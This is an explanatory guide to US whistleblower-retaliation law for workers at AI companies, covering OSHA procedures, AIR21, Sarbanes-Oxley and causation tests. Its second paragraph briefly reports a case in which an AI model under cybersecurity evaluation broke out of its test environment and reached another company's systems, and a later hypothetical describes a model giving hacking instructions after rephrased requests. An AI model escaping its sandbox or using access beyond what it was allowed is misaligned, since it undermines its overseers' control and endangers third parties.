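# Retaliation complaints by workers at AI companies: filing, investigation and court routes in the United States

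## What a retaliation complaint is and where one can be filed

A retaliation complaint is a worker's formal claim that an employer punished them for doing something a law protects, usually reporting wrongdoing or a danger. The punishment may be a dismissal, a demotion, a threat or a bad reference. In the United States, the complaint may go to a government agency, to a court, or to an agency first and a court afterwards, depending on the law that covers the original report. Congress has passed dozens of these laws since 1970, most of them for a single industry or kind of misconduct, and the states have added their own, but no federal law protects everyone in private employment who speaks up.

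This arrangement suits workers at AI companies poorly, because people who test or secure AI models can learn of a danger before anyone outside the company does, and the danger may break no law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

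### The report and the complaint

A whistleblower may make a report and later file a retaliation complaint. The report describes fraud, a hazard or a breach of law, and goes to a manager, a regulator or someone else who can act on it. The retaliation complaint describes what the employer did to the worker in response. In a flowchart that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published for workers in August 2025, the worker raises a concern, the employer acts against the worker, and only then does the worker have grounds for a complaint. OSHA, which is part of the Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal laws, many of which don't concern workplace safety.

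Reports of misconduct and complaints of retaliation often go to different offices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, takes reports of securities fraud, but a worker who wants a job back has to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department or a court. Telling a regulator about a dismissal, even as part of a full report, may therefore not count as filing a retaliation complaint.

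The complaint also has its own deadline. According to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, by the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, workers have from 30 days to three years to file, depending on the law, generally counted from when the employer retaliates or when the worker becomes aware of it. Someone who spends the first two months after a dismissal perfecting a report to a regulator may already have lost the claims with the shortest deadlines.

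A retaliation complaint can succeed even if the worker's original report was wrong, because OSHA generally protects a mistaken report if the worker had a reasonable, good-faith belief that a violation had occurred or could occur. Showing that the report was correct does not establish why the employer dismissed the worker. When OSHA accepts a complaint under the workplace-safety law, it tells the employer who filed it.

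### The four elements of a claim

To find unlawful retaliation, OSHA must determine that the worker engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew of or suspected it and took an adverse action, and that the protected activity caused the adverse action. Most retaliation laws use some version of these four elements.

A safety tester works for a privately held AI company in San Francisco. In March she finds that she can get a new model to give working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network by rephrasing the request a few times. She emails her manager to say the company should not release the model yet. In April the manager takes her off the release team. In May the company dismisses her, citing missed deadlines.

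Protected activity is a report, testimony or refusal that a given law forbids an employer to punish. The tester wrote only to her manager, but that does not rule out protection, since OSHA generally counts internal reports. The content of her email is a problem because most of these laws protect a worker who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of a particular body of law, and her email describes a danger without naming any violation. Some statutes do protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even where no law has been broken. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, cites an Illinois statute that covers all employees in the state and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. The tester does not work in Illinois or for the federal government, so neither law covers her.

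Knowledge is simple to show if the manager who received the email also decided to dismiss her. It is harder to show if an executive who had never seen the email drew up the layoff list. She would then need evidence that somebody had told the executive about her warning, or that the executive at least suspected she had made it.

The dismissal is clearly an adverse action. The April reassignment may also be one, because OSHA counts a reassignment that affects a worker's prospects of promotion. It also counts threats, harassment, cuts in pay or hours, and blacklisting, which means deliberately interfering with a worker's chances of finding another job. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that anti-retaliation laws generally do not cover a retaliatory investigation by the employer, a defamation suit against the worker, or the publication of the worker's personal details online. If the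 company had kept the tester on the payroll and opened a leak inquiry into her, she might have had no grounds for a complaint.

The remaining issue is causation. The tester can point to the timing, anything her managers wrote about the email, and colleagues who missed deadlines but kept their jobs. The company will point to the deadlines. Who wins may depend on how strong a link the law requires and which side has to prove it.

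### The vocabulary of proof

The worker normally has to prove all four elements by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary standard in civil cases, which means showing that each element is more likely true than not. Retaliation laws differ most in what counts as causation.

Under a but-for test, the worker must show that the employer would not have taken the adverse action without the protected activity, though that activity need not be the only reason. OSHA's interpretive rule *Discrimination Against Employees Exercising Rights* (2021) confirmed that this test applies under the workplace-safety law.

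Under a contributing-factor test, the worker has to show only that the protected activity played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. That standard is well above a preponderance of the evidence but below the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

Suppose the evidence shows that the tester's email irritated her managers and played some part in her dismissal, but leaves it equally likely that the company would or would not have dismissed her over the deadlines anyway. She loses under the but-for test because she must prove it more likely than not that she would have kept her job if she hadn't sent the email. On the same evidence, she wins under the contributing-factor test because the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have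 dismissed her anyway, and an even chance falls far short of that standard.

A worker may also see the term "motivating factor", which means a protected activity that was one of the employer's actual reasons for acting against the worker. OSHA's 2013 fact sheet *Your Rights as a Whistleblower* gives "contributing or motivating factor" as the test without distinguishing between laws. The 2021 rule made that description out of date for the workplace-safety law.

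### At-will employment and the separate laws

The tester needs a specific law on her side because employment is at will by default in every state except Montana. Either the employer or the worker may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law forbids it. Under this rule, an employer may lawfully dismiss someone for sending an unwelcome email.

State courts have made their own exception, which typically bars employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, suggests that an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win on this ground. Workers can't be sure of this protection before speaking up, because what counts as established public policy varies by state and depends heavily on the facts. The Institute for Law & AI warns that even a worker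 with a lawyer will often find the result difficult to predict.

Statutes give firmer protection within narrower limits. Each one covers certain subjects and employers, and often only reports to certain recipients. The federal railroad law, for example, protects railroad employees who report violations of rail-safety law or gross misuse of federal railroad money. The workplace-safety law applies to private employers in general, but it concerns hazards to workers. Some laws protect only disclosures to bodies such as Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), while others protect statements to the public. A worker who falls outside any one of a law's limits has no claim under it, however serious the matter.

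The result looks haphazard because Congress has tended to legislate after something went wrong. In finance, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) reviewed forty laws, eleven of which Congress had enacted after 1999. Finding them all takes some work. For its *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, the Congressional Research Service searched the federal code for words such as "discharge" and "demote" near words such as "employee". The laws in OSHA's investigations manual cover subjects from asbestos in schools to money laundering, but none is about AI. The technology industry as a whole has no dedicated whistleblower statute either.

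Small differences in the tester's case would change which law fits it. If the company's shares traded publicly and it had told investors that the model passed its hacking tests, her email might count as a report of fraud on shareholders, which Sarbanes-Oxley covers. If she had written about faulty wiring in the server room, the workplace-safety law would fit best. If she reasonably believed that the release would break any federal, state or local law, she could use California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the state Labor Code, which protects reports made inside the company as well as to government. On the facts as given, section 1102.5 probably would not protect her. The Institute for Law & AI considers a similar example, in which a company releases a model that can help someone make biological weapons, and concludes that the section would not protect an employee who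 warned the government unless the company had also violated some law or regulation.

### Three designs for enforcement

Some laws let only the Labor Department sue an employer for retaliation. They include the workplace-safety law and the laws on asbestos in schools and on shipping containers. For these laws, OSHA tells workers in its flowchart, "You cannot sue on your own." The worker files a complaint with OSHA, and if the investigation finds retaliation, the case goes to the department's lawyers, who decide whether to take the employer to federal court. If they decline, the worker cannot sue under that law.

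A larger group of laws requires the worker to go through OSHA before going to court, a duty lawyers call "exhaustion". Under these laws, OSHA can itself order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. A party that objects can have an administrative law judge within the Labor Department rehear the case from the start. Many of the newer laws also let the worker start a new case in federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within a set time, a right lawyers call the "kick-out". Much of this procedure comes from AIR21, an aviation law passed in 2000.

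Other laws let the worker go straight to court, as with some securities claims and many claims under state law. The worker controls the case from the start and may be able to get a jury trial, but no government investigator collects the evidence.

Congress has occasionally prohibited retaliation without giving workers a way to seek relief. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds cites the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act as an example.

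These are the offices a worker at an AI company is most likely to deal with:

| Office | Role |
|---|---|
| OSHA | Investigates retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal laws |
| Office of the Solicitor, Labor Department | Decides whether to sue the employer where only the agency can |
| Administrative law judges, Labor Department | Hear a case afresh after a party objects to OSHA's findings |
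| Administrative Review Board, Labor Department | Hears appeals from those judges |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Takes reports of securities violations; does not decide a worker's own claim for a lost job |
| Inspectors general | Investigate retaliation complaints from employees of federal contractors |
| National Labor Relations Board | Takes charges from workers whose employer punished them for acting with or on behalf of co-workers |
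| California Labor Commissioner | Investigates retaliation complaints under the state Labor Code |

### Where the law stands in December 2026

No federal retaliation law written for AI workers appears to be in force. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues were still proposing amendments to it in July 2026, in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress often finishes that bill in December, so its status is worth checking before relying on this paragraph. A broader discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has whistleblower provisions. On 9 October, the Office of Rep. Jan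 Schakowsky announced another proposal in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), for workers at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator. For now, workers use existing routes, including Sarbanes-Oxley or the workplace-safety law where they cover the worker's concern, the labor board where colleagues acted together, and state law for much of the rest. In California, the state routes are section 1102.5, the public-policy exception and, since the beginning of 2026, SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which protects certain safety staff who warn of catastrophic risks or report violations of that law.

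## 1970 to 2000: the Labor Department investigation that later laws copied

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the retaliation provision of the federal workplace-safety law, is only three paragraphs long. Under the text in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, an employer may not fire or otherwise discriminate against an employee for filing a complaint under the act, testifying in a proceeding or exercising any right the act grants. The employee has 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who must investigate, report a decision to the employee within 90 days and sue the employer in federal court if they find a violation. Congress later wrote longer procedures for the nuclear and aviation industries, and the aviation version became the model for many of the laws that followed.

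### Workplace hazards under section 11(c)

OSHA reads the protected rights broadly. Its January 2025 fact sheet, *Protection From Retaliation for Engaging in Safety and Health Activity*, lists telling a manager about a hazard, asking for the safety data sheet on a chemical and reporting an injury. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022), the agency's instructions to its investigators, adds talking to the media about unsafe conditions. The punishment doesn't have to affect the person's job, so an employer who files a false criminal charge against a former employee may violate section 11(c).

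The law protects a refusal to work only if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, refuses in good faith, has no alternative assignment and, where possible, has first asked the employer to fix the problem. There must also be no time for an inspection, unless one has already taken place.

At an AI company, section 11(c) could cover an engineer who complains that a robot being tested can strike the people working beside it. It would not cover the safety tester's warning about hospital networks, because the danger is to patients rather than her colleagues. Section 11(c) should still apply when the hazard comes from software, such as a model that controls the robot and does not respond to the stop button, if the fault endangers the engineer's colleagues. But much of what worries people who test the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, threatens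 people outside the workplace.

The thirty-day filing period starts the day after the employer has both made the decision and told the worker. Someone who learns on 1 May that her job will end on 30 June must file by 31 May, while she still has the job. California and other states run their own OSHA-approved safety programs, and workers there can also file under the state's equivalent of section 11(c). Filing with the state does not extend the federal deadline.

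OSHA sends a case it considers strong to the Labor Department's regional lawyers, who need the Justice Department's permission to sue. If either office decides that the case is unsuitable for court, OSHA dismisses the complaint. The statute, however, reads as though a lawsuit follows whenever the Secretary finds a violation.

A worker can challenge the dismissal of her complaint by writing to OSHA's Directorate of Whistleblower Protection Programs within 15 days of receiving the dismissal letter. The directorate can uphold the decision, order more investigation or send the case to the department's lawyers. If the case reaches the lawyers and the Justice Department still refuses to sue, OSHA will generally dismiss it again. The worker cannot ask for another review or sue on her own, so the claim ends there.

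Section 11(c) has some advantages for the few AI workers whose complaints it covers. OSHA can subpoena witnesses and documents, a power it lacks under most of the other retaliation laws it enforces. If the Labor Department sues, it handles the case for the worker and can seek punitive damages as well as reinstatement, back pay and compensation for distress.

### Nuclear law and the worker's own hearing

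The Energy Reorganization Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and has since amended, protects workers who report violations of nuclear-safety law. It covers people who work for reactor operators, other holders of federal nuclear licenses, or their contractors and subcontractors. An AI company that supplies software to a reactor operator could count as a contractor, depending on the arrangement.

A nuclear worker whose complaint OSHA dismisses can still get a hearing before an administrative law judge, without needing permission from the department's lawyers. The worker has 180 days to file and has to meet only the contributing-factor test. Six environmental laws, among them the Clean Air Act, also give the worker a hearing, but they have a 30-day deadline and a motivating-factor test. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* sets out how these laws differ from section 11(c) and from AIR21:

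| | Section 11(c) | Environmental laws | Energy Reorganization Act | AIR21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to file | 30 | 30 | 180 | 90 |
| Causation test | But-for | Motivating factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor |
| Worker can get a hearing without the department's lawyers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OSHA can order immediate reinstatement | No, a court must order it | No | No | Yes |
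| Worker can move a delayed case to federal court | No | No | After 365 days | No |

AIR21 gives workers less time to file a complaint than the nuclear law does, and it doesn't let them move the case to court if the agency delays. Its main advantage for workers is that an order to reinstate them takes effect before the hearing.

### AIR21 from complaint to court of appeals

AIR21 protects people who give their employer or the federal government information about violations of aviation-safety rules, and people who file or testify in proceedings about them. Under the current text, set out in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, the employer must be an airline, an aircraft or component manufacturer, or a contractor, subcontractor or supplier of one. An AI company that sells crack-detection software to an engine maker might count as a supplier, but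 the act does not define that word. Federal Aviation Administration guidance on who can use the law mentions contractors and subcontractors but not suppliers.

The worker, or someone acting for the worker, has 90 days to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, who has delegated the investigation to OSHA. The department must then notify the employer and the aviation regulator in writing of the allegations and the substance of the supporting evidence, so the company is likely to learn early what the case is based on.

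Before investigating, the department must decide whether the worker has made a prima facie showing that the protected activity contributed to the punishment, meaning a case that would succeed if nobody contradicted it. If the worker has not, the department must dismiss the complaint. At this stage OSHA looks for some details on each of the four elements rather than full proof, and it takes them from an interview as well as the written complaint.

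The employer can stop the investigation at this point by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is hard to prove on paper before an investigator has questioned the managers involved. A company would have a good chance if it had signed the dismissal papers before the worker made any report, but probably not if it offered only a manager's statement about poor performance.

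If the case continues, the department has 60 days from receiving the complaint to investigate and issue findings. The employer may respond in writing, meet an investigator and present statements from witnesses. The department then decides whether there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the complaint has merit, a lower standard than the worker must meet at a hearing. The act sets no specific consequence for missing the deadline, but it does allow a lawsuit to compel the Secretary to perform a mandatory duty.

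If the Labor Department finds in the worker's favor, it issues a preliminary order requiring the employer to end the violation, reinstate the worker with back pay and pay compensatory damages. The worker can also ask for reasonable costs, including lawyers' fees. AIR21 does not provide for punitive damages. A worker who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

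Either side has 30 days to object and request a hearing. If nobody objects, the findings become final and no court can review them. An objection suspends every part of the order except reinstatement, so the company has to take the worker back while it contests the case. Lawyers call this preliminary reinstatement. OSHA may occasionally order the company to pay the worker's wages instead, for example where returning would be unworkable.

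A reinstatement order binds the employer before any judge has heard a witness, so OSHA must first let the employer see the case against it. OSHA normally sends a "due process letter" with the relevant evidence, removing the identities of confidential witnesses. The company then has ten days to reply, meet the investigator and offer rebuttal statements. If OSHA orders reinstatement and the company refuses to comply, the Labor Department can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

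Under AIR21, OSHA normally takes no part in the hearing before the administrative law judge, even if its investigator found for the worker. The worker, with or without a lawyer, must present witnesses and documents and prove that the protected activity contributed to the punishment. OSHA's manual cites *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), in which the Supreme Court observed that an investigator may be unable to judge who is telling the truth without a full hearing. Favorable findings therefore help the worker mainly through the reinstatement order and the pressure on the employer to settle.

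A party that loses before the judge can petition the Administrative Review Board, which decides these appeals on the Secretary's behalf. AIR21 does not mention the board, but it requires the Secretary to issue a final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing. If nobody petitions, the judge's decision can become the final order. The regulations set a short deadline for petitioning, so the worker should check it as soon as the judge's decision arrives.

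The losing side has 60 days after the final order to appeal to the federal court of appeals for the area where the violation happened or where the worker lived at the time. The court reviews the department's decision without holding a new trial, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order unless the court says so. If an employer ignores a final order, the worker or the Labor Department can sue to enforce it, and the aviation regulator can impose a fine.

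### A poor review and a safety report

In this hypothetical case, AIR21 covers a company that supplies crack-detection software to an aircraft-engine manufacturer. In January an engineer there receives a below-expectations rating in his annual review because he finishes documentation late. On 3 March he tells the quality manager that the software failed a test required by federal aviation rules and that the company recorded it as a pass. On 24 March the company dismisses him, citing the January review in its letter.

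He first has to show that his report was a contributing factor in his dismissal. OSHA uses a court's definition of the term, which covers anything that, alone or with other factors, "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". He does not have to prove that the review was unfair or that the company made it up. It helps him that he was dismissed three weeks after the report and that his supervisor complained in a message that he "went behind our backs".

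If a supervisor knew about the report and recommended dismissal because of it, OSHA attributes that knowledge and motive to the executive who signed the letter on the supervisor's recommendation. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory. Because of it, arguing that the executive had never heard of the report won't help the company much.

The company must now prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him without the report. OSHA's manual describes this as showing that the outcome was "highly probable or reasonably certain". A genuine bad review isn't enough by itself, because the issue is how this company treats employees who get such reviews. If it had dismissed everyone with the same rating that quarter, and had drafted the engineer's termination letter in February, it might well win. If four colleagues with the same rating are still employed on improvement plans,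 and the company's handbook requires a written warning that he never received, it will probably lose.

The choice of law can decide a close case. Suppose the engineer's report was a substantial reason for the dismissal and the only remaining question is what would have happened without it. Judges don't assign percentages to this, but rough ones show the difference between the three tests:

| Chance the company would have dismissed him anyway | But-for test (section 11(c)) | Motivating-factor test (environmental laws) | Contributing-factor test (AIR21) |
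|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Worker wins | Worker wins | Worker wins |
| 50% | Company wins | Worker wins | Worker wins |
| 60% | Company wins | Company wins | Worker wins |
| 95% | Company wins | Company wins | Company probably wins |

AIR21 matters most in the 60% row, where the company loses even though it has shown that it would more likely than not have dismissed him.

### Filing with OSHA today

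According to OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint*, the agency prefers its online form for retaliation complaints but also accepts them by letter, fax, email or telephone, or in person, in any language. The date of the postmark, email or call generally counts as the filing date, which matters on the last day of a deadline. The worker does not have to name the right law, because OSHA is responsible for determining which of its laws apply.

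The worker cannot file anonymously. OSHA's *Online Whistleblower Complaint Form* warns that the worker's name and allegations will go to the employer. For the same reason, the worker should leave witnesses' names off the form and can give them to the investigator later. A worker who only wants a hazard inspected can instead file a safety complaint, which OSHA accepts anonymously.

OSHA can excuse a late filing in unusual circumstances, such as when the worker had a debilitating illness, a natural disaster occurred, or the employer concealed the punishment. Lawyers call this tolling. If a worker mistakenly sends a retaliation complaint to an agency that cannot grant relief, OSHA may also treat it as filed on the date that agency received it. OSHA does not excuse a late filing because the worker didn't know the deadline or had filed an internal grievance, a private lawsuit or an arbitration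 claim. Settlement negotiations alone are not an excuse either, so an AI worker who spends six weeks negotiating severance could lose a section 11(c) claim unless the company has agreed in writing to extend the deadline.

Since March 2026, OSHA has been able to close some complaints without speaking to the worker. *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (Keith, 2026) adopts the federal directive for Alaska's state program and attaches its full text. An investigator may close a complaint at intake if, on its face, it falls outside every law OSHA enforces, is late with no sign of an excuse, or raises a safety concern without alleging retaliation. OSHA sends the worker a letter with its reasons, and the worker has 15 days from delivery to respond. A response within that time reopens the case and keeps the original filing date. After the 15 days, the worker has to file again, and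 the filing deadline may have passed.

This makes the wording of the first complaint more important for AI workers. "They fired me for saying the model was dangerous" could appear to fall outside the laws OSHA enforces. If the worker had also reported that the company was misleading its shareholders, or that a robot had injured a technician, but left that out of the complaint, she might not get the interview in which it would have come up. The complaint should give the dates, what the worker reported (including any possible legal violation) and to whom, who knew about the report, what the employer did, and why the worker connects that action to the report.

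Complaints that pass intake go to a screening interview, usually by phone or video. If something essential is missing, OSHA normally allows about ten days to supply it. If the complaint still falls short, the worker can agree to an administrative closure. OSHA then does not send the complaint to the employer, but she gives up any review. She can instead insist that OSHA formally open and dismiss the case. The employer then learns of the complaint, but she keeps the right to object, which under AIR21 and similar laws leads to a hearing before a judge.

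The Labor Department's budget proposal for the 2027 fiscal year would leave OSHA with section 11(c) and move complaints under its other retaliation laws to a new Office of Civil Rights. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports that 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower staff would also move. The proposal would not change the laws' deadlines or burdens of proof, but anyone filing under a law other than section 11(c) may need to check which office is taking complaints.

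### The investigation

Once OSHA opens a case, it sends the employer a copy of the complaint and asks for a position statement, the employer's written account of what happened and why. The employer normally has 20 days to respond, though OSHA may extend this. OSHA also tells the employer to preserve its emails, notes and other records, and asks each side to give the other a copy of whatever it submits.

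The worker should name every relevant employer in the complaint. Many people who test or label data for AI companies work through staffing firms, and OSHA wants the complaint to name both the staffing firm and the company where the person works. If the complaint leaves one out, a court may later question whether the worker used the agency procedure against that employer. Under some laws, including section 11(c), a manager who carried out the retaliation can also be personally liable.

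The investigator is neutral and does not represent the worker. OSHA tells its investigators not to rely on an employer's position statement unless evidence supports it or nobody disputes it. They should ask whether the alleged misconduct happened, whether the company followed its own disciplinary rules, whether it treated other people the same way, and whether its attitude toward the worker changed after the report. Once the employer has replied, they should also interview the worker again for a rebuttal. This is the worker's best chance to explain, for example, that the missed deadlines the employer cites belonged to another team.

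Ordinary employees can speak to the investigator in private, without the company's lawyer. Company representatives generally may sit in on interviews with current managers, but a manager who wants to help the worker can ask for a confidential interview. OSHA promises witnesses confidentiality only as far as the law permits, and a judge may require their names to be disclosed around the time of a hearing. Under AIR21, OSHA cannot subpoena documents from a reluctant company, but it can warn the company that the agency may assume the missing evidence would have been unfavorable.

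Before dismissing a case, the investigator holds a closing conference with the worker to explain the recommendation and hear any new evidence. If the recommendation favors the worker under AIR21 or a similar law, the conference is with the employer and may include settlement talks. This step may be changing, because OSHA's *Policy Documents* lists a closing-conference pilot dated 3 August 2026.

A worker who would rather have a judge decide can ask OSHA to end its investigation early. Under AIR21 she can ask after 60 days, provided OSHA has interviewed her and both sides have had a chance to respond. OSHA may refuse, for instance because the case raises an important new issue. If it agrees and the evidence so far doesn't show reasonable cause, it dismisses the complaint and she can request a hearing. She reaches a judge sooner, but without a reinstatement order and perhaps without evidence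 that the investigator would have found.

Many AI workers have contracts that send employment disputes to arbitration. OSHA can pause its investigation while an arbitrator considers substantially the same facts and rights, and may later accept the result. It should accept the result only if the arbitrator had the power to decide the retaliation issue, the process was fair and the remedy was adequate. Reinstatement without back pay, for example, would not be adequate.

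The two sides can settle at any point in the investigation, and OSHA offers mediation in some cases. If they settle privately, the case stays open until OSHA reviews the agreement and lets the worker withdraw her complaint. A worker who withdraws gives up the right to object and cannot have the case reopened, so she has good reason to check that the settlement covers everything she wants before she signs.

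### What evidence to keep

The most useful evidence usually shows how the employer treated the worker before and after the report, such as performance reviews, the report itself, replies to it, disciplinary letters and the termination notice. The employee handbook is useful because it shows which steps the company was supposed to follow. OSHA also suggests gathering recent pay stubs, a job description, the names of the managers who made the decision and a list of witnesses and what each one knows. Workers don't need any of this to file, and a worker close to a deadline should file first.

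OSHA asks for documents that the worker obtained lawfully. This can limit what workers at AI companies provide, because the best proof of a safety problem may be a confidential evaluation or internal messages. Copying company files before leaving could give the employer a separate reason for the dismissal, or grounds to sue. A dated private note of what a document contained and where the company keeps it is safer, if it leaves out confidential details. The note also helps an investigator ask for the right record. A worker who already has sensitive files should talk to a lawyer before sending them anywhere.

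OSHA also expects the worker to preserve texts, photographs and social media posts about the dispute, including those on an old phone. The agency doesn't return what it receives, so the worker should send copies and keep the originals. A worker who has lost her job must look for another and keep records of applications and earnings, because otherwise her back pay can shrink. She should also get advice before turning down an unconditional offer of her old job, since refusing it ordinarily stops back pay from accumulating.

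## 2002 to 2024: securities laws open the federal courts

AIR21 gave aviation workers a hearing inside the Labor Department, but a worker whose case stalled there could not take it elsewhere. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress adapted the AIR21 procedure in section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at companies with publicly traded securities. Section 806 also lets them move their case to federal court if the department is slow. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened section 806 and created a second claim that workers can file directly in court. Neither law mentions AI, but both can protect a worker who reports that a developer has misled investors about its models. Section 806 now covers more AI workers because SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares in 2026.

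### The reports that section 806 protects

The current text, in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, protects an employee who reports conduct that she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. She can report it to a federal regulator or law-enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The section also protects employees who testify or otherwise help in a proceeding about such fraud.

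Journalists are not on that list. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that section 806 did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. Outside auditors are a better choice. According to a National Law Review note on *Gloss*, the Administrative Review Board accepted a report to an external auditor as protected because auditors have authority to investigate this kind of misconduct. An outside AI evaluator may have no such authority, so a worker who tells only the evaluator risks having no protection.

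OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018) explains what counts as a reasonable belief. The worker must actually believe that a violation has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and someone with the same training and experience must be able to share that belief. She doesn't have to name a law, but she must describe the conduct specifically enough for the company to investigate it. Reports made as part of her ordinary job also count, which matters to safety testers because their job is to find faults.

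### When an AI safety concern becomes a securities matter

Section 806 does not protect warnings about hazards, because a dangerous model is not in itself a fraud. It therefore does not cover the safety tester who wrote to her manager that a model could help someone break into a hospital's network. Her position changes if the company's annual report states that its released models give no such help, her results show that they do, and management knows it. She could then report that the company is deceiving investors about something that matters to the value of their shares, which is the kind of report section 806 protects.

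The statement to investors needs to be fairly definite. Courts often treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" as corporate optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on. A worker's complaint has much stronger support if the company reported a test result, claimed to have completed a particular review before release, or denied that an incident took place.

OSHA's position is that a report of wire fraud, a deliberate scheme to get money through false statements sent electronically, can qualify for protection even if the fraud has nothing to do with shareholders. For example, if a publicly traded AI developer emailed doctored safety results to a hospital chain to win a contract, an employee who objected would have a reasonable claim to protection.

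A worker's retaliation complaint can also rest on having reported a suspected breach of SEC rules. Listed companies must have procedures for getting important information to the people who write their public reports. Since 2023 they have also generally had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. An engineer who learns that executives have decided to conceal a material theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could report a suspected breach of the disclosure rule.

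The tester would therefore do better to write "the annual report says the model refuses these requests, and in my tests it answered them" than "this model isn't safe to release". OSHA does not require such wording, but a federal judge may be stricter, as a former head of security at WhatsApp found in 2026.

### From OSHA to a jury

A worker has 180 days from the retaliation, or from the day she became aware of it, to file a section 806 complaint with OSHA. Congress originally allowed 90 days, and that figure still appears in older guides, such as the one by Greenberg, Lechner and colleagues (2008) in *2008 Midwinter Meeting Report*. OSHA investigates under the AIR21 rules, so the contributing-factor test applies and the agency can order the company to reinstate the worker before any hearing.

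If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision 180 days after a worker files a complaint, she can start a new case in federal district court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. The court considers the dispute afresh, without deferring to OSHA's findings. Either side can demand a jury, and the AIR21 burdens of proof still apply.

A worker who plans to sue can lose that option by missing the 30-day deadline for objecting to OSHA's findings. Suppose OSHA dismisses the tester's complaint in the third month and she does nothing until day 180, when she expects to sue. By then the dismissal is final and she can no longer go to court. To keep the case open until she can sue, she needs to object and request a hearing before the deadline. After suing, she has seven days to send the department a copy of the court complaint.

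Greenberg and colleagues, writing for an American Bar Association committee, describe what a worker gives up by moving her case from the department to federal court. The department has looser rules of evidence and expects less formal pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case. In court she can subpoena witnesses and have a jury hear her case, but early reinstatement is available only in the department's process. A worker whom OSHA has already ordered back to her job should find out what will happen to that order before she moves her case.

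The remedies are broadly the same in either place. A worker who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, back pay with interest, and "special damages", which include her legal costs. Federal appeals courts have allowed damages for distress and harm to reputation as special damages, but section 806 does not provide for punitive damages. Much of an AI worker's pay may be in shares that had not vested when she lost her job. She can argue for those too, because the section entitles a worker who wins to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole".

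An employment contract signed before a dispute arose cannot require arbitration of a section 806 claim. For workers whose contracts require private arbitration of everything else, this alone may be a reason to file one.

Section 1107 of Sarbanes-Oxley also made some retaliation a crime. Anyone who knowingly harms a person for giving a law-enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense commits a felony, whether or not the employer is a listed company. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, so a worker cannot use this section to get her job back.

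### Murray v. UBS and the employer's motive

Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him in 2012. Murray filed with the Labor Department and sued after the 180 days had passed, and in 2017 a jury found in his favor. The federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

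In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court. It held that a worker has to show that her report contributed to the way the company treated her, but not that anyone bore her ill will. The Court gave the example of an employer that moves a worker because it thinks he would be happier in a job without SEC reporting duties. Good intentions are no defense if his report led to the move. The employer can defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing without the report.

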